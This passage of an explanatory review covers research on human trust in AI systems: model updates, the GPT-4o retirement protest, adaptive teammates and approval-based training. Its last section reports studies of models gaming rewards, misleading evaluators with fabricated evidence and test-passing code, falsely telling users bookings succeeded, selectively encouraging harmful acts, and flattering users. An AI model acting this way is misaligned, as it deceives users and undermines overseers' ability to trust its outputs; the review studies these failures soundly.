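The right choice was the version with the higher average score over 18 boards. People who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly significantly more often than either of the other groups that could choose. Their advantage was largest for harmful updates. They rejected 72.7% of these, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. The two groups accepted helpful updates at about the same rate.

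The result was different when the researchers judged the versions only on the board that participants had corrected. When an update improved the agent on that board, people who saw the same board again kept the update 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board where the versions differed most. When an update made the agent worse on that board, the two groups did not reliably differ.

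| What people saw | People | Average score of the final agent | Rating of the agent's skill compared with their own (1 to 7) | "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice only | 69 | 8.11 | 3.09 | – |
| The same board | 62 | – | 3.13 | 5.06 |
| A random board | 76 | 9.02 | – | 4.47 |
| The board with the biggest difference | 73 | 9.77 | 3.64 | 4.55 |

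The group that received only a notice made no choices, so its results show how often the updates themselves helped. The updates improved the agent in 74% of comparisons on the corrected board but in only 65% across all 18 boards.

Solomon and colleagues think that people in the other groups often assumed an update was an improvement. This may partly explain why those who saw the same board again adopted 58% of harmful updates. But the system chose each update to match their corrections on the boards they had seen, so some updates may have been better on those boards and worse on others. Participants could have judged what they saw accurately and still made the wrong choice. Similarly, a programmer who tests a new version only on the bug she reported won't find out whether it broke something else.

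People also thought the same-board display best showed the effect of their feedback. A company that chose a display by asking users how well it explained an update could therefore pick one that helps users less when an update is harmful.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. In the group that saw the biggest difference, people who handed the round to the agent had better agents than people who did not. The other groups showed no such pattern. This suggests that people who saw the biggest difference calibrated their trust better, although they did not delegate significantly more often than those who had seen the same board or only a notice.

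Finding the most revealing board was easy in this study because the researchers had a scoring rule and could run both versions on any board. Nobody has a scoring rule for what each user wants from a writing assistant, but a developer could still look for requests on which the two versions' responses differ most and let users judge those.

Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and others which found that telling users a model had been updated could help to repair their trust after a failure. This depends on the provider disclosing the update, and the notice alone doesn't show whether people should trust the system again.

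### The retirement of GPT-4o

People outside laboratories rarely get to compare two versions of a system before one replaces the other. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

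The changes went beyond access. OpenAI had already rolled back an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, no matter which model the user had chosen.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the person had built work or routines around GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. 6.3% expressed both, so roughly two-thirds expressed neither.

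Users also objected to losing the choice of model itself. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and betrayal. Some of the link with rights is probably due to overlap between the categories, since complaining that a company has taken away a choice is close to claiming a right to it. Lai used separate word lists for lost choice and for rights, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

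A larger study followed the campaign until March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards up to two categories:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
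|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

These figures are provisional. Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on 200 posts, using five models and one human researcher. Agreement between the human and the models was moderate to good for the main categories. The first category combines trust with emotional support, so it does not measure trust alone.

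Both studies describe only people who used the campaign's hashtag. Someone who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had little reason to post under it. A few active people can also strongly affect the percentages, because Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, averaging about four posts each, and Wu's from 6,270, averaging about ten. The percentages describe arguments within the campaign and can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed.

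### Reactions to other releases

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 668,063 posts made between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities about AI systems, without selecting them by a protest hashtag. A language model identified which systems each post mentioned and classified its attitude as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then compared posts about each provider's models before and after a release.

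| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

After GPT-5, more posts complained about removed features, forced upgrades, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour. Many of these complaints declined after GPT-5.1, including those about trust and reliability. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery because people complained less but did not become enthusiastic.

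The results for other releases show that such changes are hard to attribute to the model alone. Claude 4 came out alongside the general release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and many of the favourable posts were about the tool. Much of the anger about DeepSeek R1 came from people who couldn't get access because of high demand. Posts about DeepSeek in the comparison rose from 119 to 2,253, so most of the people complaining were probably new to the discussion.

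Reddit posts from before and after a release may come from different people, so a more negative discussion doesn't mean that any individual lost trust. Reddit users who discuss AI are likely to be more technical than most users, and people may be more inclined to post when something annoys them. Negative posts outnumbered positive ones by almost two to one over the whole period. The study is better suited to comparing reactions to different releases than to measuring what users in general think.

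The posts also can't show whether the reactions were justified. A complaint that GPT-5 was worse might come from someone who had not yet learned to use it, or from someone whose tasks were affected by negative flips. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to run the same requests through both models.

### Lost skill and lost attachment

People who complain about an update may have lost a skill or something they cared about. Some people in Lai's study had put a lot of work into learning GPT-4o's quirks, developing prompts for it and building routines around its output. An update can make what they learned obsolete.

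*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) helps explain how this happens. A prompt never states everything its writer wants, and the writer comes to depend on what the model does by default. The study compared how well different versions of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 met particular requirements. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Declines of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out as for those it stated. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim. Someone who had never needed to ask for this would have found that the same prompt no longer worked as well.

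Attachment differs from trust because the person values this particular system, not just what it can do. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." A perfectly compatible update, as Bansal and colleagues define it, could still disappoint these users if it changed the system's manner. They might also trust the new model to give correct answers and still miss the old one.

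Either loss can damage trust in the provider. Some users took the removal of GPT-4o as evidence about OpenAI's motives and accused it of cruelty or betrayal, even though beliefs about the designers' purpose might be expected to survive an update. The most common theme in Wu's data, found in 15.3% of posts with interpretable text, was the company's response and how far people could trust it.

The two losses need different remedies. People should regain lost skill with practice, as the players did when they relearned Marvin's errors. Advance notice, a period with both versions available and examples of what has changed should make this easier. These measures help less when someone has lost a companion, although a period of overlap would at least give them time to say goodbye, as one user wrote they had wanted to do.

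Many people have both complaints. Of the posts in Lai's study that mentioned dependence on GPT-4o for work or routines, almost half also expressed attachment. In Wu's study, 63% of the posts that cited personalised support or a history of working together also cited trust or a continuing relationship. A model that has helped someone with creative work every day for a year may be both a tool she knows well and something like a colleague.

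OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Restoring the model in August 2025 gave them six more months to adapt their prompts and routines. If lost skill had been the main problem, protest should have been weaker at the final retirement in February 2026, but the number of posts peaked around then. That points towards attachment or anger about the decision, though the campaign had also had six months to organise, and some users may have kept relying on GPT-4o instead of learning to use its replacement.

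## Do people trust AI teammates that adapt to them?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT changed for everyone, whether or not the new model suited them. Other systems adapt to each person they work with. This might make them easier to trust, because their behaviour comes closer to what that person wants. But the person also has to keep up as the behaviour changes.

Researchers have built agents that adapt to a partner's preferences, way of playing or level of trust. Adapting to people's preferences has raised their trust when the agent would otherwise have suited them poorly, but has made little difference when the agent already suited them. Almost all the evidence comes from short computer games, many of them played by students.

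### Learning what a partner wants

In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), 12 engineering students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and an AI adviser recommended whether to use an armoured robot for protection. Using the robot took extra time, but going in without it meant injury if a gunman was inside.

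Good advice therefore depends on how much the person cares about health compared with time. The adviser represents this as a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

The adviser has to estimate w from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, the adviser gives every possible value of w a probability and updates it after each choice:

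new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × chance of the observed choice if w is correct

People sometimes follow advice simply because they trust the adviser, so the model has to allow for this. It assumes that someone with trust t accepts a recommendation outright with probability t, and otherwise decides for herself, usually choosing the action with the higher expected reward. If q is the chance that she would have chosen the recommended action herself, then

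chance of following the advice = t + (1 − t) × q

In this model, the adviser learns less about people who trust it more, because they rarely overrule it. Suppose the adviser thinks a participant is equally likely to be cautious or hurried. Without advice, she would use the armoured robot at this site 90% of the time if she is cautious and 30% of the time if she is hurried. Her trust is 0.5. If the adviser recommends going in without the robot and she uses it anyway, the probability that she is cautious rises from 50% to 75%. If the adviser recommends the robot and she agrees, the probability rises to 59%, because she might have agreed out of trust. If her trust were 0.9, her agreement would raise it to 52%.

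The students completed one mission with each of three advisers. One did not learn and assumed the student shared its weights. Another learned the student's weights and used them to predict the student's trust and choices, but still pursued its own goals. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them as its own. In questionnaires after each mission, students reported the most trust in the third adviser, and they also followed its advice most often.

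However, the advisers that kept their own goals were a poor match for the students. Bhat and colleagues set those advisers' weights from a uniform distribution, which on average gives health and time equal weight, but most people in this task care more about health. The study therefore could not show whether adapting would still help if the fixed adviser had started with sensible goals.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and the same co-authors, 2023) reports two larger experiments that tested this. In the first, with 30 students, the adviser began with an estimate of w based on earlier players. In the second, with 24 students, it began with the uniform distribution.

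| Starting estimate | Adviser | Average trust (0 to 1) | Advice followed (out of 40) | Intention to rely (1 to 7) | Workload | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Did not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| Good | Learned but kept its own goals | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| Good | Adopted the person's goals | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Did not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
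| Uniform | Learned but kept its own goals | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Uniform | Adopted the person's goals | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

When the starting estimate was good, adapting did not significantly affect trust. When it was uniform, students trusted the adapting adviser much more, felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Their actual performance did not improve significantly, even though the researchers scored it by each student's own stated preferences.

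Students still trusted the adapting adviser with the uniform start slightly less than the fixed adviser with the good start (0.65 compared with 0.73). The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students, but it suggests that learning during the mission recovered about three-quarters of the trust lost because of a bad starting estimate. A company that already knows what most of its users want may gain little by adapting to each of them, except for those with unusual preferences.

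When the starting estimate was good, students were less willing to rely on the adapting adviser than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable. The adapting adviser may also have given slightly worse advice, because an estimate based on a few dozen choices can drift from a good starting point. Performance was lower with the adapting adviser, but not significantly. The difference in willingness to rely on the adviser was the only significant one among seven measures, so it could be due to chance.

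Nobody in this task could be wrong about how much health was worth to them, but people can be wrong about facts. A system that adapts to their mistaken judgements may win their trust while making their decisions worse. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes switching between two models, one trained to agree with the person, which preserves trust, and the other trained to be right where the person tends to be wrong.

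### Working out how a partner plays

Two people can pursue the same goal in different ways. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent, TALENTS, that tries to identify a new partner's strategy within minutes. The researchers tested it in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and must deliver dishes on time.

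The researchers recorded many games between simulated players. A neural network compressed these recordings into short numerical descriptions, and a second procedure sorted the descriptions into groups, each representing a strategy. They then trained TALENTS to cooperate with partners from each group. During a game with a person, TALENTS predicts what someone using each strategy would do next and gives more weight to the strategies whose predictions match the person's actions. It updates only its estimate of the partner, not how it plays with each type of partner.

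People may switch strategies during a game, which creates the same problem as counting all of a system's past results equally. Suppose there are two strategies, A and B, and each move is four times as likely under one as under the other. After 20 moves that point to A, an agent that counts every move equally would need another 20 pointing to B to become undecided. TALENTS avoids this by taking a small share of the weight on each strategy after every move and dividing it equally among all of them. If that share is 5%, B overtakes A after three moves that point to B.

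When the researchers changed a simulated partner's strategy halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without this sharing step failed to adjust and scored worse.

They also recruited 119 people online to play three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the two agents that didn't identify their partner's strategy. People trusted TALENTS more than the simpler of those two agents, but not significantly more than the other, which had trained with a wider range of simulated partners. The trust analysis seems to have included only about 64 participants after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, so it could have missed a modest difference. Four minutes may also be too short for people to notice that an agent is adjusting to them.

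Adapting did not help in every kitchen layout. In one where the two players had clearly separate jobs, TALENTS scored lower with simulated partners than the simpler agent did (57 points to 79 in one comparison). The researchers think this is partly because the layout already determined who did what. Training with many unskilled partners had also given TALENTS less practice at succeeding in the task.

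### Warning people who rely too much

An agent can also respond to signs that a person trusts it too much or too little. In their experiment with the pothole-inspecting drone, Okamura and Yamada tried to detect overtrust from people's choices, without questionnaires or sensors. Their method compares the chance that the drone is right with the chance that the person would be right without it. The system treats it as a sign of overtrust if she uses the drone when she would do better herself, and of undertrust if she does the work herself when the drone would do better.

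Okamura and Yamada tested four warnings about overtrust, which they call trust calibration cues. Once the weather turned bad, people did better by inspecting the images themselves. A single choice that suggests overtrust might be a slip, so the system warns the person only if they also made the same kind of choice at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct inspections, bad weather |
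|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups that received warnings inspected significantly more images by hand once the weather turned bad. The written message worked best, perhaps because it referred directly to the person's choice. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. But people were right about 86% of the time when they inspected images themselves in bad weather, so switching to manual inspection should have raised accuracy by roughly the 12 points seen with the written message. The experiment was probably too small to confirm the gain.

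The experiment measured reliance but not trust, so people may have changed their behaviour to follow the message without trusting the drone any less. The weather also stayed bad once it worsened, so someone who responded to the message by giving up on the drone altogether would have looked perfectly calibrated. Okamura and Yamada would have had to bring back the good weather to see whether people used the drone again. They also did not test warnings about undertrust.

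Their method also misses some miscalibrated trust. A person who thinks a 70% reliable drone is right 90% of the time overtrusts it, but if she is right 95% of the time herself, she will do the work by hand and the system will not detect her overtrust. The method can also detect overtrust where there is none. Automatic inspection was faster, so someone in a hurry might use it while knowing that it was less accurate. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting the comparison for such reasons, but the system would need information about those reasons.

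The system also needs an accurate estimate of the drone's reliability. This was easy to get in the experiment because the drone did not learn and the experimenters controlled its reliability. For an assistant that changes every few hours, a warning based on last week's reliability could lead people to trust it too much or too little.

### Apologising after a failure

After a failure, an agent may try to repair trust. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed people first-person videos of a house search in which a drone scouted ahead and gave advice. Halfway through, the drone gave wrong advice. It then apologised to some participants by expressing regret and explaining the error, and said nothing to the others. The drone followed a script and did not learn from its mistake.

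One experiment involved 64 civilians and the other 65 military participants. Among the civilians, trust fell less after the error if the drone had said how certain it was when giving the advice, and recovered more if the drone apologised. Neither effect was significant among the military participants, although both groups trusted the drone more overall when it communicated its uncertainty. The effects may still be similar in both groups, so this is only weak evidence that soldiers respond differently. Participants were also watching videos, and wrong advice had no consequences for them.

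The apology combined regret with an explanation, and these could affect calibration differently. An explanation can help people predict when the drone will fail again, but the regret gives no information about its reliability. If an apology restores trust while the cause of the error remains, people may overtrust the system. An accurate statement of uncertainty before the error is more useful for calibration, because people can decide how careful to be before they act on the advice.

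### When the system estimates how far to trust a person

Trust calibration usually means adjusting people's trust in machines, but a machine that shares work with people also has to decide which tasks to leave to them. Artificial trust is a system's estimate of how far it can rely on a human partner for a task. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) divides it into the belief that the person can do the task and the belief that she will do it.

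A system cannot observe either directly. Drawing on research about trust within organisations, Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest looking for signs of ability, benevolence and integrity. For example, a system might judge ability from how successfully someone completes tasks, benevolence from whether they help when asked, and integrity from whether they do what they said they would.

They tested these ideas with 54 people who collected supermarket products alongside simple artificial agents in an online game. Signs of all three qualities were related to trustworthiness, but people's strategy for playing the game, and how they weighed its benefits and drawbacks, mattered more. Someone might ignore a request because the detour would lose her too many points, even though she is capable and usually helpful. A system that interpreted this as a lack of benevolence would wrongly predict how she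 would behave when helping lost her few points. The researchers had no independent measure of how trustworthy anyone was, so they compared the signs with people's own assessments and with their success in the game.

A system that allocates work according to artificial trust also affects what it can learn. Suppose it estimates a programmer's chance of success at each type of task from her successes and failures, starting with a Beta(1, 1) prior, and gives her a type of task only if the estimate is at least 0.5. If she fails the first task, the estimate falls to 1/3. The system then stops giving her those tasks, so the estimate stays at 1/3 however much she improves elsewhere. Occasionally giving her a low-risk task of this type would let the system correct its estimate. Okamura and Yamada describe the same problem for people, who can't discover that their trust in an AI system is wrong unless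 they change how they rely on it.

The programmer may also notice that the system has stopped giving her certain work. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* that how a system allocates work and how it communicates those decisions can affect a person's trust, and therefore how well she cooperates. If she feels that the system underestimates her, she may stop helping it, which would lower its estimate of her further. They propose an experiment on how a system should account for people's willingness to do particular tasks and discuss it with them, but do not report results.

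A system can also use its estimate of a person's trust to plan its work. Bhat and Shi describe an earlier experiment in which a robot arm moved easy objects first to build trust, then harder ones once trust was high. This order reduced interruptions. But success with easy objects is weak evidence that the robot can handle hard ones, and a system rewarded for approval could exploit trust gained this way.

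### When both partners learn

In the studies so far, the agent adapted, or seemed to, while researchers measured how people reacted, but co-learning requires both sides to change. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) gave 45 people and a virtual robot different knowledge. The robot had the information that another earthquake was coming and that jammed doors needed two rescuers, while the people knew that mud slowed movement and that badly injured victims needed two people to carry them.

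The robot's learning was only partly real. Participants' actions affected its later behaviour, but the researchers had decided in advance what it could learn and what would trigger each change. For example, if someone stood next to an injured victim for long enough, the robot came to help, and from then on it helped with such victims without being asked.

One group had to learn from the robot's movements, such as rocking back and forth in front of a jammed door. For the other group, the robot added explanations and instructions when people did not respond, and headquarters prompted participants to think about the robot's behaviour. These participants could also explain things to the robot.

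The extra communication helped people understand their partner. In the group that received it, 78% learned to recognise when an earthquake was coming, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also about twice as likely to notice that mud slowed the robot down. But they found the task more mentally demanding and rated their trust in the robot no higher. They were hit by fewer earthquakes but did no better on the other measures of performance.

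This communication could be useful without raising trust. Someone who understands a robot better may trust it more with doors and less with routes through mud, so her overall rating stays the same. Van den Bosch and colleagues also warn that most participants filled in the questionnaire very quickly and rarely used the ends of the scale, so it may have missed real differences.

People invented explanations for the robot's behavior when they did not understand it. One participant thought the robot was allowed to walk through mud but humans were not. Others thought it was doing nothing when it was sheltering in a doorway. Someone who makes this mistake might think the robot is lazy and trust it less, even though it is showing her how to stay safe.

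In an earlier experiment, *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot did learn from its partner. Seven people each trained an agent by playing with it for 80 trials, and later played with their own agent and several others. They tended to perform better with agents that behaved more like the one they had trained. Each pair may have developed its own way of playing, in which case a person would lose some of her skill if the agent were replaced. However, one of the agents most similar to the participants' own was an expert, so people may have done well with it simply because it played well.

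People also adapt to agents that do not learn from them. In the classroom study by Nixon and colleagues, students used more social language with the supportive version of the AI teammate from the first session onward. A change in people's behavior is therefore not enough to show co-learning. The study lasted five weeks, much longer than the games, but each session included only about ten minutes of team chat.

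### Adapting while staying predictable

Suppose a programmer and an AI agent split a review of 100 files, and each wants every file reviewed exactly once. They start with 40 each, leaving 20 unreviewed. If both respond by taking on all 20, they review 60 each and duplicate 20. If both then drop 20, they are back to 40 each. They could repeat this forever, even though both are cooperating and responding sensibly to what the other just did.

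If the agent stays at 40, the programmer can solve the problem by moving to 60. They can also solve it by each making up half the shortfall. Even if only the agent moves halfway, the error halves each time and soon becomes negligible. An agent that adapts slowly can therefore be a better partner than one that reacts fully to every change, because it gives the person something steady to adjust to.

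Whether partners settle also depends on what they want. Yuan et al. (2022) found that people and a system could come to understand each other in real time when the system inferred people's values from their feedback and explained itself to them. As Bhat and Shi describe the experiment, the person supervising a group of robots knew the true goals from the start. The robots' estimates of those goals could therefore move towards a fixed target while the person learned what the robots had inferred.

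In a game of tag, each player wants to do what the other doesn't expect. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment by Parekh and Losey in which a robot learned where people would hide, people learned where it would look, and both kept changing in response. The two sides might still reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing alone. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports this kind of convergence in three experiments with a simple game.

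But an equilibrium can be bad for one partner or for the team, and people may exploit a very predictable agent. In a driving experiment reported in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people repeatedly met a robot car trying to merge into their lane. They took increasing advantage of a robot that reliably gave way, and gave it the highest median trust rating, 5. A purely assertive robot received a 2. An adaptive one got people to yield about as well as the assertive one and received a 3. A designer who aimed only for high trust would therefore have chosen the robot that was worst at merging.

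*Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025) found that AI teammates that matched people's social expectations could increase trust, but that a mismatch lowered it more and also reduced performance. An agent that is unsure what its partner expects may therefore do better to keep its usual manner until it has more evidence.

An agent can also tell people what it has learned, so they don't have to guess from its behaviour. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that this brings people's expectations closer to what the robot can do and increases their trust in how it will behave, though it does not claim that every kind of trust will rise. If a programmer learns that her assistant has inferred she doesn't care about tests, she can correct it, but she also has good reason to check the code it wrote under that assumption.

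## Can a system learn to win trust it does not deserve?

In the driving experiment, people gave the highest trust rating to the robot car that was worst at merging. A system that learns from people's approval could also come to win trust it does not deserve, without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever people approve of, and they sometimes prefer an answer that only seems good to one that is good.

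### How approval shapes a system

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a response they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the chatbot on these reactions. Meta first trained a reward model on a million past responses, some with hearts and some without, to predict how likely a response is to get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four responses to each prompt, and Meta adjusted it towards the one with the highest score.

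This works well as long as people like good answers best. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant whether her login code is secure, and it isn't. A flattering answer tells her that the code looks excellent, while a blunt one points out the flaw. If only 20% of users check what they are told, the share who approve of each answer might look like this:

| | Flattering and wrong | Blunt and right |
|---|---|---|
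| Users who check (20%) | 10% | 90% |
| Users who don't check (80%) | 80% | 50% |
| All users | 66% | 58% |

The wrong answer wins by eight points, even though users who check overwhelmingly prefer the right one. The right answer would win if more than about 27% of users checked.

A reward model that scores flattering answers only slightly higher can still teach an assistant to flatter users almost all the time. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are flattering at first, the reward model always scores them slightly higher, and the developer trains the assistant on the highest-scoring answer in each set of four. At least one of the four will be flattering 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the assistant learns to match the selected answers exactly, 34% of its answers will be flattering after one round, 81% after two and nearly all after three. Real training moves more slowly, because developers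 limit how far the model can drift and combine approval with other rewards.

More ratings of the same kind would not help, since they would only measure the eight-point lead more precisely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people who rate answers for training sometimes prefer sycophantic ones to correct ones.

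Meta tested its method on real users by comparing three versions of the chatbot. Training used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the versions differed only in how much weight it gave to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
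| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it repeatedly to people who were still talking. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 responses, while "bye" appeared in about 2,080 more responses per 100,000.

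The chatbot learned from users' past reactions and did not learn during the test. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on expert raters' judgements. Han and colleagues did not measure trust.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model's errors harder to spot. RLHF trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgements. In one task, a small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In another, a second model wrote programs.

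During training, two reward models scored the answers in place of human judges. One had been trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. Programs earned a reward for passing two easy tests, because students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they judged correctly, and the models did not learn from their judgements.

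| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. They made up more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

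A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software had cut the training passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all. Training therefore mostly rewarded answers for sounding right, with little chance to reward them for being correct. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything either.

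Chandna and colleagues retested one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They blame the original result entirely on the missing information. But when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the older model or another part of the original set-up must have contributed to the hacking.

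They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The original study is now weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is still informative about what happens when a model can't work out the right answer. Deployed assistants also face this problem, for example when a programmer asks about a file that the assistant can't open.

### Treating susceptible users differently

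The models in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about who would judge them. Chatbot users, however, reveal a lot about themselves, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would teach a model to exploit this. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The training was real, but the users were simulated by other language models.

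In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

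Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop claiming that bookings had succeeded and start talking users out of booking instead.

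The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the study can't show how common such users are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real people's ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It found that conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where a distortion seemed to have already happened, the share was well below average for distorted values or actions but above average for distorted beliefs. One possible reason is that people can regret something they did, while someone with a false belief doesn't know that it is false. The paper measured what users approve of, but did not test what a model would learn from their approval.

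Agreeable behaviour can also raise trust directly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in which Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI increased people's trust and dependence and made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. If so, a system that learns to please will gain trust even if it becomes no more reliable. Users may not correct this themselves. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who received no feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong.

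### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal to the model's training based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

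Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because users had reacted well. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just taught the model to earn. The trial was therefore poor independent evidence that the model had improved.

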